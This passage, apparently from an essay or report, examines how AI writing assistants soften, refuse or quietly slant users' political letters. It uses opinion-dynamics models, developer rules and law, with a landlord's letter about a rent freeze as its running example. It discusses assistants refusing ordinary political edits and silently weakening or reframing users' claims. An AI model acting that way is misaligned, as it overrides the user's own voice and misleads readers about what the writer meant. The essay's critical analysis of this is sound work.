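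A silent edit can also lead to self-censorship later. If the landlord reads three softened letters and concludes that this is how people write to a council, he may leave "theft" out of the fourth before the assistant sees it. That would be the kind of conformity Penney describes. Sherif's participants likewise kept the group's answer when they were alone. The people whose unassisted messages became more positive in the experiment by Huq and colleagues may also have learned a norm from the conciliatory suggestions, or they may just have been answering friendlier messages.

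When someone asks an AI assistant for a "professional" letter to the council, it is unclear whether he is censoring himself. If he chose that word because he thinks the council ignores angry people, he has decided to hold back and the assistant has carried out his decision. If he only wanted the spelling fixed, he has not censored himself. The finished letters could be identical, so researchers would have to ask him why he made the request.

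### What a refusal can teach

A visible refusal is much closer to a chilling effect. If an assistant refuses to edit the landlord's sentence, he may conclude that "theft" is unacceptable and avoid it even when he writes by hand. Penney's theory gives two reasons to expect this. A refusal responds to one person's own words and often leaves the rule unclear, so the user has to guess what else might be off limits.

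There are also reasons to expect little effect. The refusal only inconveniences the landlord, who can rephrase the request, try another product or send his original sentence. He may decide that the refusal is silly. Stoycheff's participants saw three reminders of a far more intimidating observer, and their overall willingness to speak did not fall. But those reminders were general, whereas a refusal concerns something the user has just tried to say.

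Warnings had little effect in experiments on AI-assisted writing, but those warnings were about the AI. A message that criticizes the user's own sentence could have more effect, because it implies that the user has done something wrong.

How often users meet refusals also matters. In the Oversight Board's test, models refused requests to criticize rulers more often for countries that punish such criticism, so any learned self-censorship would probably be strongest among the people who already have most to fear. To measure this effect, researchers could give people two political writing tasks and randomly make the assistant refuse some requests in the first. Everyone would then do the second task, on a related subject, without AI. If the people who had met a refusal made weaker claims, they would have learned from it to hold back.

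Some of that caution might be welcome. Norton points out that people who fear violence from a speaker also speak less and differently. If a warning persuades the landlord to delete a threat he had no right to send, the tenant may feel safer replying. Deleting "theft" doesn't protect anyone in this way, so a study that counted only how many sentences people removed would miss this difference.

### What people think others believe

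A large amount of softened text could also make people more cautious by changing how they perceive public opinion. For that to happen, readers would have to form a different impression of each writer, treat those writers as typical of the public, and then adjust what they say themselves.

The British experiment is good evidence for the first step, but its AI-assisted writers seemed more confident and extreme, and less angry. If readers generalized from such paragraphs, people who believed they were in the minority might see the majority as more united, and the spiral of silence theory predicts that they would then speak less. The calmer tone could have the opposite effect by making disagreement seem safer.

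The second step is less certain. Röttger and colleagues asked readers about individual writers but did not ask them to estimate public opinion. People also learn about public opinion from polls, elections and conversations, which assistants do not edit. A reader who suspects that AI wrote a letter may not treat it as evidence of anyone's opinion. The effect should be largest for local questions such as a rent freeze, where there may be no poll and a councillor has little evidence of public opinion except letters and public meetings.

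Research by Matthes and colleagues on the spiral of silence is relevant to the third step, from beliefs about others to willingness to speak. An experiment could connect all three steps by showing people either a hundred original letters about a rent freeze or the same letters after AI editing. Participants would estimate how many local people opposed the freeze and how strongly, then write to the council themselves. The letters would need to be real, because a researcher who made up the softened versions could easily exaggerate the softening.

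A council could run a simpler check by adding an anonymous question to the form people use to submit letters: "How strongly do you oppose or support the rent freeze?" If AI-assisted letters sounded milder than their writers' answers, and unassisted letters didn't, the assistant would be the likely cause. If both sounded milder, people would probably be censoring themselves.

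## How small edits add up across a population

A council could compare letters with their writers' anonymous answers to measure how far AI had moved the letters from their writers' views, but it still wouldn't know whether reading one another's edited letters had changed residents' opinions. Researchers have studied that question mostly with mathematical models, in which a small, consistent edit can shift average opinion by more than the edit itself. The size of the shift depends on how people respond to what they read, and nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a real platform.

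### Why a shared lean doesn't cancel out

A single model's editing habits add up across a population, whereas those of unrelated editors largely cancel out. Real cases usually fall in between, because editors share some habits with each other, as do different models.

Suppose each of 1,000 newspapers has a letters editor whose edits lean by 5 points on a 100-point scale, some toward landlords and some toward tenants. If *r* is the correlation between any two editors' leans, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average lean of *n* editors is typically 5 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

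| Who edits the letters | Correlation between leans | Typical average lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated editors | 0 | 0.16 points |
| 1,000 editors with some shared habits | 0.2 | 2.2 points |
| Three models, each with a third of the letters | 0.77 | 4.6 points |
| One model | Not applicable | 5 points |

The correlations in the table come from research on forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probability of 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

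This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody expected produces a large error in every forecast. Even forecasters with nothing in common would therefore have somewhat correlated errors. The human figure also comes from different questions.

Models from different companies edit in similar ways. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this may be because the models learned from much of the same internet text. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

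Individual writers have little reason to avoid using the same AI model as everyone else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Similarly, one assistant might write the best letter for every landlord and every tenant but give the town council a less accurate picture of opinion in the town.

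### A model of edited opinions

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* adds an AI editor to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of social influence from 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against the rent freeze, say) and 1 (in favor). In every round, people form a new opinion by mixing the view they started with and the views their neighbors express:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbors' expressed opinions

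A person's neighbors here are the people whose posts or letters they read, and some neighbors can have more influence than others. The number λ (lambda) measures how stubborn a person is, from near 0 for someone who mostly follows other people to 1 for someone who never changes their mind.

Without AI, neighbors express exactly what they think. With AI, an opinion *x* reaches readers as *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν. Here ν (nu) is the opinion the assistant treats as neutral and leaves unchanged, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of a writer's distance from ν that remains after the edit. If ν is 0.5 and *m* is 0.8, a landlord's opinion of 0.1 reaches readers as 0.18.

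The same formula describes both softening and directional drift. An assistant with a ν of 0.5 softens both sides equally, while one with a ν of 0.9 moves almost everybody toward the tenants' side.

Suppose the town leans slightly against the freeze, with an average opinion of 0.40, and the assistant edits everyone's letters with ν = 0.5 and *m* = 0.8. The first batch of edits moves the average letter by (1 − *m*)(ν − average), which is 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.020. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias.

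People then read the letters, adjust their opinions and write again, and the assistant edits the new letters too. If everyone's λ is 0.3, the town's average opinion rises from 0.400 to 0.414, then to 0.422 and 0.426, and settles at 0.432. Each rise is 56% as large as the one before, because people give 70% of the weight to what they read and editing preserves 80% of a change in opinion.

The total shift is the one-off bias times a multiplier:

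multiplier = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

Here the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59, so the final shift is about 0.032. On a 100-point scale, a 2-point edit has changed average opinion by about 3.2 points.

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the assistant to an "invisible neighbor" who always holds the same opinion, the assistant's neutral point ν. In each round of this example, 30% of a person's opinion comes from their own initial view, 56% from their neighbors' real opinions and 14% from ν. The neighbors form their opinions in the same proportions, so once opinions stop changing, the town's average opinion is 68% its initial average and 32% ν.

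This exact result holds only if everyone is equally stubborn, the assistant edits everyone's text, and everyone has the same total influence on others. A popular columnist breaks the last condition, because the columnist has thousands of readers and the landlord has few.

Even then, the multiplier exceeds 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If *m* is 0.8, λ must be below about 0.44. When λ is 0.5, the final shift is 0.017, which is less than the one-off bias. When λ is 0.9, which may be more realistic for a landlord who is losing money, the shift is only 0.002.

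Lighter edits produce a smaller one-off bias but a larger multiplier. If *m* is 0.95, the bias falls to 0.005 and the multiplier rises to 2.09, for a final shift of 0.010. That shift is smaller than with heavier edits, but a larger share of it comes from repetition. A writer who compared one draft with its edited version would see only about half of the final shift.

### Softening that an average can't show

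If the town's average opinion is instead 0.50, the same as ν, the one-off bias is zero and the average never moves. But the gap between the letters of a landlord at 0.1 and a tenant at 0.9 shrinks by a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64. A survey that reported only the average would not show this change.

Their private opinions may also become milder, depending on whose letters they read. Suppose half the town are landlords at 0.1 and half are tenants at 0.9, and each group reads only its own side's letters. Without AI, nobody would change their mind. With the assistant from the example, landlords end up at 0.23 and tenants at 0.77. Landlords shift because they read other landlords' softened letters and conclude that the writers are less opposed than they really are. The average is still 0.50, but the gap between the groups' private opinions has fallen by about a third.

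If everybody instead reads a fair sample of the whole town's letters, the average letter they see is 0.50 with or without AI. Either way, landlords end up at 0.38 and tenants at 0.62, so the assistant changes how their letters sound but not their private opinions. In this model, then, softening changes private opinions most among people who already agree with one another.

### When only some people use AI

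If a randomly chosen share φ of the town uses the assistant and everyone reads a fair sample of letters, the same formulas hold, with the only change being that φ(1 − *m*) replaces 1 − *m*. The table again uses the town with an average opinion of 0.40.

| Share using the assistant | One-off bias | Multiplier | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020 | 1.59 | 0.032 |
| 60% | 0.012 | 1.82 | 0.022 |
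| 20% | 0.004 | 2.13 | 0.009 |
| 3.4% | 0.0007 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

The last row uses the share of newspaper opinion pieces that a detector flagged as at least partly AI-written in 2025. At that level, the final shift is less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, which is too small for any poll to detect. The 60% row is close to the estimated share of Change.org petitions that involved AI in late 2023, but petition readers also get their opinions from many places where few people use an assistant.

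### Simulations on Twitter

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a real network of 81,306 Twitter accounts with nearly 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to the edits that Gemma 3 12B had made to real posts, which mostly moved the posts toward one side of each issue. Each simulated user started with a view for or against the topic, typically around 0.75 or 0.25. In the main comparison, a random 60% of users had AI edit everything they wrote, and the simulation ran for 100 rounds.

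On abortion, average opinion always shifted in the direction of the model's bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was nearly balanced and the model favored the minority. In the most extreme case, the shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The 8.9 multiplier is the highest value across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinion. It is a ratio, so the size of the shift depends on the one-off bias. If that bias is 1 point on a 100-point scale, the shift is about 9 points, but if it is a tenth of a point, the shift is less than 1. Under the straight-line formula, the multiplier can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight people give their own initial view. That limit is 2.3 when λ is 0.3, and reaching 8.9 would require a λ of about 0.1. The fitted curves and the unequal influence of real accounts may allow a larger multiplier at a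 given λ, but people debating abortion don't typically give their own initial view as little weight as 0.1.

The simulation assigned starting opinions at random, whereas people on social media tend to follow those who agree with them. Any errors in the classifiers that scored Gemma's edits would also affect the simulation's results. The average opinion behaved similarly on networks from Facebook and Google Plus. Some individual opinions in the Twitter and Google Plus simulations never settled, although the average did.

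### Assumptions that could change the result

The main simulations also assume that the same people use AI throughout. That is unrealistic if people with strong views prefer to write for themselves, so Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a version in which users became less likely to use AI as their opinions moved away from the middle. They also let users become less stubborn when their neighbors disagreed with them.

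The paper reports that average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when strong opinions discouraged AI use more, and when disagreement reduced stubbornness less. Both findings are puzzling because the main simulations showed larger shifts with more AI use and less stubborn users. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may be a real effect, perhaps because people on the favored side no longer had AI tone down their posts, but the paper may also have described the two settings the wrong way round.

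Another assumption is that readers take edited text at face value. A councillor who knew that the assistant softened letters could try to correct for it, but would overcorrect by treating every letter as edited. If 60% of the town uses AI and real opinion is 0.40, the average letter scores 0.412. The corrected average is then (0.412 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 0.39, which is almost as far from real opinion as the uncorrected one. Ignoring every letter that sounds like AI would remove the assistant's influence, but also exclude the opinions of the people who used it. There is little sign that readers make such corrections unprompted, since readers in the British persuasion study found AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more convincing.

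The most important restriction may be that *m* is below 1. An assistant can still strengthen some texts under this restriction. With ν at 0.9 and *m* at 0.8, for example, a tenant at 0.70 comes across as 0.74. But the restriction rules out an assistant that makes both sides sound firmer, which is close to what happened in the British experiment, where AI made writers seem more extreme.

The formula still works when *m* is slightly above 1, as long as no text reaches the end of the scale. Suppose *m* is 1.1, so the assistant moves every writer's text 10% further from 0.5. In the town with an average of 0.40, the one-off bias is −0.010, the multiplier is 3.04 and the final shift is −0.030. The average moves about as far as it would if the assistant softened opinions by a fifth, but away from the middle. The model shows that small edits can add up, but we can only establish the direction by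 measuring real edits.

The model also assumes that people keep averaging what they read, however much they disagree with it. In *bounded-confidence* models, people instead ignore opinions too far from their own. Softening could then make a writer more influential. If a tenant at 0.75 listens only to opinions within 0.5 of their own, they will ignore a landlord at 0.20. If the assistant softens the landlord's letter to 0.26, the tenant will take it into account and move toward him.

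*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023) studied a model of opinion dynamics in which people's reliance on AI varied. Partial and full reliance had almost opposite effects on whether opinions converged. A forecast based on today's mix of users and non-users may therefore be wrong if nearly everyone starts using AI.

### When writers choose how much to steer

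In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, writers accept whatever the assistant produces. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), writers can accept the AI's default text, spend effort steering it toward what they want, or write without it, which takes a fixed amount of effort. Each writer weighs the effort against how badly the text would misrepresent them.

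People with common views accept the default because it is close enough. Those with more unusual views put in more effort, and those with the most unusual views write for themselves. Text ends up furthest from the writer's real preference for people in between, whose views differ noticeably from the default but not quite enough to make correcting it worthwhile. In the rent debate, that might be a landlord who firmly opposes the freeze but has only ten minutes to write. His furious neighbor writes his own letter and keeps the word "theft".

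If everyone uses the AI, texts always vary less than the preferences behind them. Castro and colleagues also proved that the bias in a population's texts can't exceed the AI's own bias. This seems to contradict the amplification that Tsirtsis and colleagues found, mostly because the two groups use different definitions. Castro and colleagues measure the AI's bias as the whole distance between its default and the population's average, which would be 0.10 in the rent example. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift with the effect of a single round of edits, which is 0.020. A final shift of 0.032 is larger than 0.020 but smaller than 0.10, so it is consistent with both results.

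The model also suggests why a company might miss a slight lean. Moving the default a little to one side helps nearly half of users and hurts slightly more than half, so total satisfaction barely changes. A company that tracked only ratings and complaints would have little reason to look for a problem, even as its users' texts shifted.

### When AI learns from edited text

Feedback could become stronger if developers train new models on text that older models helped to write. Castro and colleagues simulated an extreme version, in which each new model learned only from the previous round's output and everyone had to use it. In every round, more than 60% of the texts matched the default exactly. They proved that all texts eventually become identical if preferences are limited to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and spread symmetrically around the average. Letting people write without AI prevents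 this, because those with unusual views put variety back into the training data.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a central AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly learns from beliefs it has already influenced, and no way of weighting different groups' beliefs reliably improves what society learns. Separate local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, do improve what society learns. This supports the case against relying on one shared model, but only for questions with a correct answer. It could apply to whether a rent freeze reduces new building, but not to whether the freeze is theft.

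In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) calculated when such a loop would make people permanently confident in something false. In their model, the AI learns from its users, who treat its answer as independent evidence and so count their own beliefs twice. With 100 users, false confidence becomes permanent if the users and the AI each give the other's stated beliefs more than a tenth of full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people probably trust a large crowd less than the calculation assumes. People can also check facts elsewhere.

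Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents. Although some agents hedged their statements, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics rather than in the middle, so a group can lose variety without becoming moderate.

They also looked for real effects in nearly 840,000 ChatGPT conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed frequent users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. The data were messages to a chatbot, so they don't show what people published or believed.

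### Tests with people

Experiments have tested parts of these models. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues placed 25 participants on a five-by-five grid and had them choose and revise statements about a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Groups that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than all-human groups. This fits the idea that AI can bring opinions in a network closer together, but the AIs were separate participants and did not edit anyone's words. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary.

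The experiment by Huq and colleagues is closer to AI editing, because people chose whether to send the AI's suggestions as their own messages. It also casts doubt on the assumption that the network stays fixed, because suggestions written to find common ground led to more mixed groups. Just telling people to look for common ground had no detectable effect on the network. An assistant could therefore change whom people listen to as well as what they hear. In the divided town, conciliatory letters might get landlords and tenants to read one another, which would bring their opinions closer in a way the formula leaves out.

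Spiro looked for an effect in a real crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, the crowd's forecasts later moved toward what language models predicted. But this was because the later forecasts and the models' predictions were both closer to the truth, and any separate influence of AI was too small to detect. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and it used forecasts from as early as February 2023, when few people can have relied on chatbots for long. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models'.

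In the gun-law conversations studied by Argyle and colleagues, the AI's rewordings didn't change either person's policy views. If that is typical of firmly held opinions, λ is close to 1 and the multiplier is close to zero. But one conversation can't show what happens after many rounds.

Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on an online platform. LinkedIn would have suited one, because it offered to improve users' posts for more than two years before dropping the feature in 2026. A platform could give an assistant to some randomly chosen communities and privately ask members of all the communities for their opinions before and after. The study would need many separate communities because its purpose is to measure the effect of people influencing one another. Even without that influence, it would need about 970 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.032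 shift in the worked example, assuming opinions had a standard deviation of 0.25. With it, the study would need considerably more people.

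## What norms developers should adopt

Developers have to decide how an assistant should treat a political draft before a study that large is done. Research can show how an edit changes a letter, but whether a milder letter is better depends on what people want political speech to do, and they disagree about that.

### Reasons for caution

One reason to soften political writing is civility. Tenants may stop reading an argument that calls a rent freeze "theft". In the gun-law experiment by Argyle and colleagues, people who received the AI's politer rewordings became slightly more respectful of their opponents, and the assistant didn't change anyone's policy views. An assistant that removes an insult but keeps the demand seems to do some good and little harm.

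Some sentences can also harm the writer or somebody else. Suppose the landlord adds, "The councillor who wrote this law took bribes from the tenants' union." This is a factual accusation against a person readers can identify. If it is false, it wrongs her, and she could sue him. A newspaper editor would ask for proof or cut the sentence. Calling a law "theft" is different, because most readers will recognize it as an opinion. Harassment is a clearer case of harm. A letter that gave the councillor's home address and urged readers to go there could frighten her out of public life.

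Caution can also make a letter more accurate. "Rent freezes always stop new building" is easy to disprove, and changing "always" to "sometimes" would fix it. Many people also want to sound measured. A tenant writing to the person who decides whether to renew her lease may have good reason to hold back. An assistant that refused to soften her letter would override her judgment just as much as one that softened it without asking.

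### Reasons to leave the force in

In 1831, in the first issue of his newspaper, *The Liberator*, the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote of slavery, "I do not wish to think, or speak, or write, with moderation." Abolitionists called slaveholders "man-stealers". An assistant that changed this to "participants in a controversial institution" would have removed the accusation of theft, which was their argument.

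Forceful language has also served terrible causes. But if an assistant softened the language only for those causes, its developer would have to decide which causes were terrible, and few people would want one company to decide that for everybody.

Brown (2026) explains in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that most of the value of free speech comes from communicating, so speakers need *uptake*, which means that other people hear and understand them. Brown argues that a social media platform that makes a post very hard to find interferes with speech much as if it had deleted the post, and owes a justification. Softening interferes later, after the message has arrived. The councillor receives the landlord's letter but takes it to make a claim that the landlord didn't make.

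A defender of caution can use the same idea. If the councillor throws angry letters away, the landlord's original gets no uptake at all, and readers in the British experiment found AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more persuasive. But the letter needs to persuade her of what the landlord meant. If it convinces her that the freeze "may be unfair to some landlords", she might exempt the owners of small buildings, when the landlord wanted her to repeal the freeze.

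### Whose words they are

Brown describes the philosopher Sarah Fisher's argument that people who generate text with a language model aren't its sole authors, because the model makes too many of the detailed choices. Fisher concludes that such text has less expressive value than human writing and should carry a label. She makes an exception for people who adopt the text as their own, for example by pasting it into a post, because its value then comes from their autonomy. Brown asks why posting a fake video wouldn't also count as adoption if pasting a paragraph does.

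Editing makes it harder to say whether a person has adopted the assistant's words, because a landlord can sign a letter without noticing that "is" has become "may be". In a related debate about whether machines have speech rights, Brown points out that people can reflect on their words and endorse or reject them, even if they often don't bother. By that standard the hedge is the landlord's, since he could have read the letter more carefully. But the standard is fair only if he has a realistic chance of spotting the change. This is a better argument for showing him the assistant's changes than for forbidding them.

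### Who loses most

Brown quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said that free speech may require giving "those without money or influence" a real chance to be heard. Writing assistants could help or hurt such people. In the test by Tsirtsis and colleagues, opponents of feminism were far more likely than supporters to get back a tweet that took the other side. A writer whose view matches the model's usual output might never discover the problem.

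People with less polished prose face a different risk. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changes how readers see these writers more than it changes how readers see skilled ones. Less polished writers also have the most to gain. AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker, and a councillor who used to skim an immigrant tenant's letters might now read them properly.

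Some researchers think AI's leveling effect on writing is good for equality. Röttger and colleagues are less sure, because access to AI is unequal and readers may stop treating good prose as a sign of competence. But leaving weak prose alone would be a poor remedy for these problems. If a tenant asks for help with her English, an AI assistant should improve it without changing the opinion she expresses.

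### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI (2025)) contains a rule that fits the landlord's letter well. When a user asks a model to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, the model should not change anything else. In a chat, it may tell the user that other changes are warranted.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with an example in which a user asks the model only to add type labels to code that probably contains a bug. The model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and mention it underneath. The equivalent for a letter would be to correct the spelling, leave the word "theft" alone and add a note if the word seemed risky.

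Another rule in the same edition could have the opposite effect. Under this rule, models should by default take an objective point of view on contested subjects, avoid subjective terms and describe the significant positions fairly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user can change the model's tone through context alone, but must ask explicitly to change its objectivity, which shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

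"Improve this" is not an explicit request for a point of view, so a model that applied the objectivity rule to the landlord's letter could add the tenants' side, while one that applied the transformation rule would leave his position unchanged. OpenAI also tells models to fulfill requests to argue for any position, but the landlord hasn't quite asked for that either. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence saying that the position in a user's own draft counts as an explicit instruction.

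Some hedging appears even where OpenAI wants one-sided writing. In one of its examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The response OpenAI presents as good begins with the caveats that he was not necessarily "good" in a moral sense and that his regime killed millions. Few people would object to this in Stalin's case, but the same habit would weaken a letter about rent.

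The Spec also ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. That makes sense when the model is answering a question, but the claims in the landlord's letter are his own, so the model's uncertainty about rent policy is no reason to make him sound unsure.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and the current edition is dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganization around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

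Objectivity remains a strong default. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but that models shouldn't adopt one by guessing at a user's preferences. This is a good rule when a chatbot has stored the fact that its user is a landlord and he asks a neutral question about rents. The rule shouldn't affect help with his letter, because he has already written down his opinion and the model doesn't have to guess it.

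Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Political editing has many difficult cases. Any model can learn not to reverse the landlord's position, but it is much less clear what it should do with the word "theft" when he asks for something "professional".

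OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover other companies' products, whose developers have wide freedom to give the model a viewpoint. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 edition that users may not know when developers have done this. The promise also doesn't cover accidental bias, which may be what happened when Grok's instructions slanted its claims about abortion posts.

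### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms their supporters would recognize.

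"Theft" is a loaded term, so the preference for neutral language could cause trouble if Claude applied it to the landlord's letter. But the constitution also distinguishes Claude's sincere assertions from performative ones, such as a persuasive essay that a user requests. Claude isn't lying when it expresses views it doesn't hold in such an essay. A letter that the landlord will sign is also performative, so Claude doesn't need to protect its own neutrality when writing it.

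Anthropic warns in Claude's constitution that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Applying this to editing would mean watching for nudges in Claude's many small edits to users' texts as well as in its answers.

### Tests that measure answers but not edits

Both companies have published evaluations of political bias, but neither evaluation seems to measure how models change a user's draft. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. It checked for problems such as a model expressing political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, or dismissing or amplifying the user's view. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* quotes the finding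 that strongly charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. If charged drafts had a similar effect, models might edit the two sides' drafts differently, but the evaluation wasn't designed to test this.

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair requesting the same task from opposing political sides. Some prompts requested persuasive writing, but these did not include a person's draft to revise. A grading model checked whether Claude helped both sides equally well, how often it refused, and whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives.

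To evaluate edits, Anthropic would have to reverse that last measure. Acknowledging the other side often improves an answer, but an assistant that adds the tenants' case to the landlord's letter changes what he is saying. OpenAI's check for amplifying the user's view would need less adjustment, because a good editor also shouldn't strengthen a claim unless asked.

OpenAI has also released Model Spec Evals, which is meant to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. A few examples could show that a model has broken the rule on transforming text, but they couldn't reveal a 2-point lean that appears only when hundreds of drafts are averaged.

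### What American law requires

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies heavily on vendor documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions.

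The order covers government purchases, so it gives the landlord no rights, but it may affect him indirectly because companies sell similar models to agencies and the public. It also targets deliberate bias, so a model that softens letters because its raters liked polite prose could still comply. The exception for judgments that users prompt should protect one-sided drafting if it is strictly applied, but a cautious vendor might still decide that balanced text is safest to show a government customer.

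A law that directly required assistants to preserve users' opinions might conflict with the First Amendment. Brown describes *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to display and how. By extension, a company's choices about what its chatbot will write are arguably expressive too.

That argument looks weaker for silent edits. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), expressive conduct has to convey a message that an audience would recognize. People who read "may be unfair" in the landlord's letter will think he wrote it, so they won't recognize a message from an AI company. No court appears to have considered this.

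### Why European law barely applies

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis et al.) reviews the legal provisions that might have prevented an assistant from biasing a user's text, and concludes that both of the EU's main technology laws allow it.

| Provision | What it covers | Why it probably doesn't reach the landlord's letter |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation for general-purpose models | It is unclear whether companies must test for nudged opinions |
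| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks from the largest models | A bias in users' texts probably doesn't count as one |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems intended to influence votes | Writing assistants have another purpose |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of deepfakes and some AI text on public matters | Text is exempt if a person reviews it and takes editorial responsibility |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Systemic risks on very large platforms, including to civic discourse | Nobody has shown that biased edits cause this kind of harm |

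The AI Act applies in stages, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the Act as not yet in force, but that doesn't affect their main argument, which is about what the rules cover.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the AI Act could apply if research showed that these design choices influence opinions or votes. Such evidence may not be enough under the Act's Annex III, which depends on what a system is intended to do. The Digital Services Act looks more promising, since it already mentions civic discourse and lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. Enforcement is a separate problem. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all the platforms had pulled out of a commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

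For now, then, the norms depend mostly on the developers.

### Keep the claim and make the smallest edit

An assistant should keep the writer's stance and its strength, adding neither hedges nor certainty, unless the writer asks for a change. The Swedish audit suggests that models can keep to a side when a prompt names one. But in both the tweet tests and the British study, telling models to preserve the writer's meaning or stance didn't solve the problem. Developers would probably have to train models to preserve stance or choose among several drafts. Röttger and colleagues tried the second approach and found that writers liked the results less, and they warn that companies have little incentive to accept that tradeoff.

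One way to separate a claim from its tone, so that an edit keeps the claim, is to ask whether an opponent would need a different reply. A tenant could answer "The rent freeze is theft" and "The rent freeze wrongly takes money that belongs to landlords" with the same argument about who is entitled to what. But the tenant could answer "The rent freeze may be unfair to some landlords" differently, for example by offering exemptions, so that edit has changed the claim.

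The writer should still decide the tone, however. Participants in the British study welcomed changes that made them seem more informative (72.5 out of 100 for acceptability) or more relevant (71.7), but generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions came across. So an assistant shouldn't treat anger as an error, but it can offer a calmer version and let the landlord choose.

The size of the edit should match the request. If he asks for a grammar check, the assistant should leave his sentence about theft unchanged. This would be an improvement, since the models Abdulhai and colleagues tested changed vocabulary heavily even when asked for minimal edits. "Improve this" is harder because it sets no limit. An assistant could return two versions, one with corrections only and one with a fuller rewrite. Two versions take longer to read, and corrections alone may give too little help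 to people who struggle with written English, so the fuller rewrite should be easy to find.

### Explain changes and raise concerns openly

When an edit changes a claim, the assistant should tell the writer, for example, "I changed 'is theft' to 'may be unfair', which weakens your accusation." General warnings about AI's habits failed in both the British experiment and the autocomplete studies. A note about one sentence lets the writer accept or reject that change, though no one seems to have tested whether it works better than a general warning.

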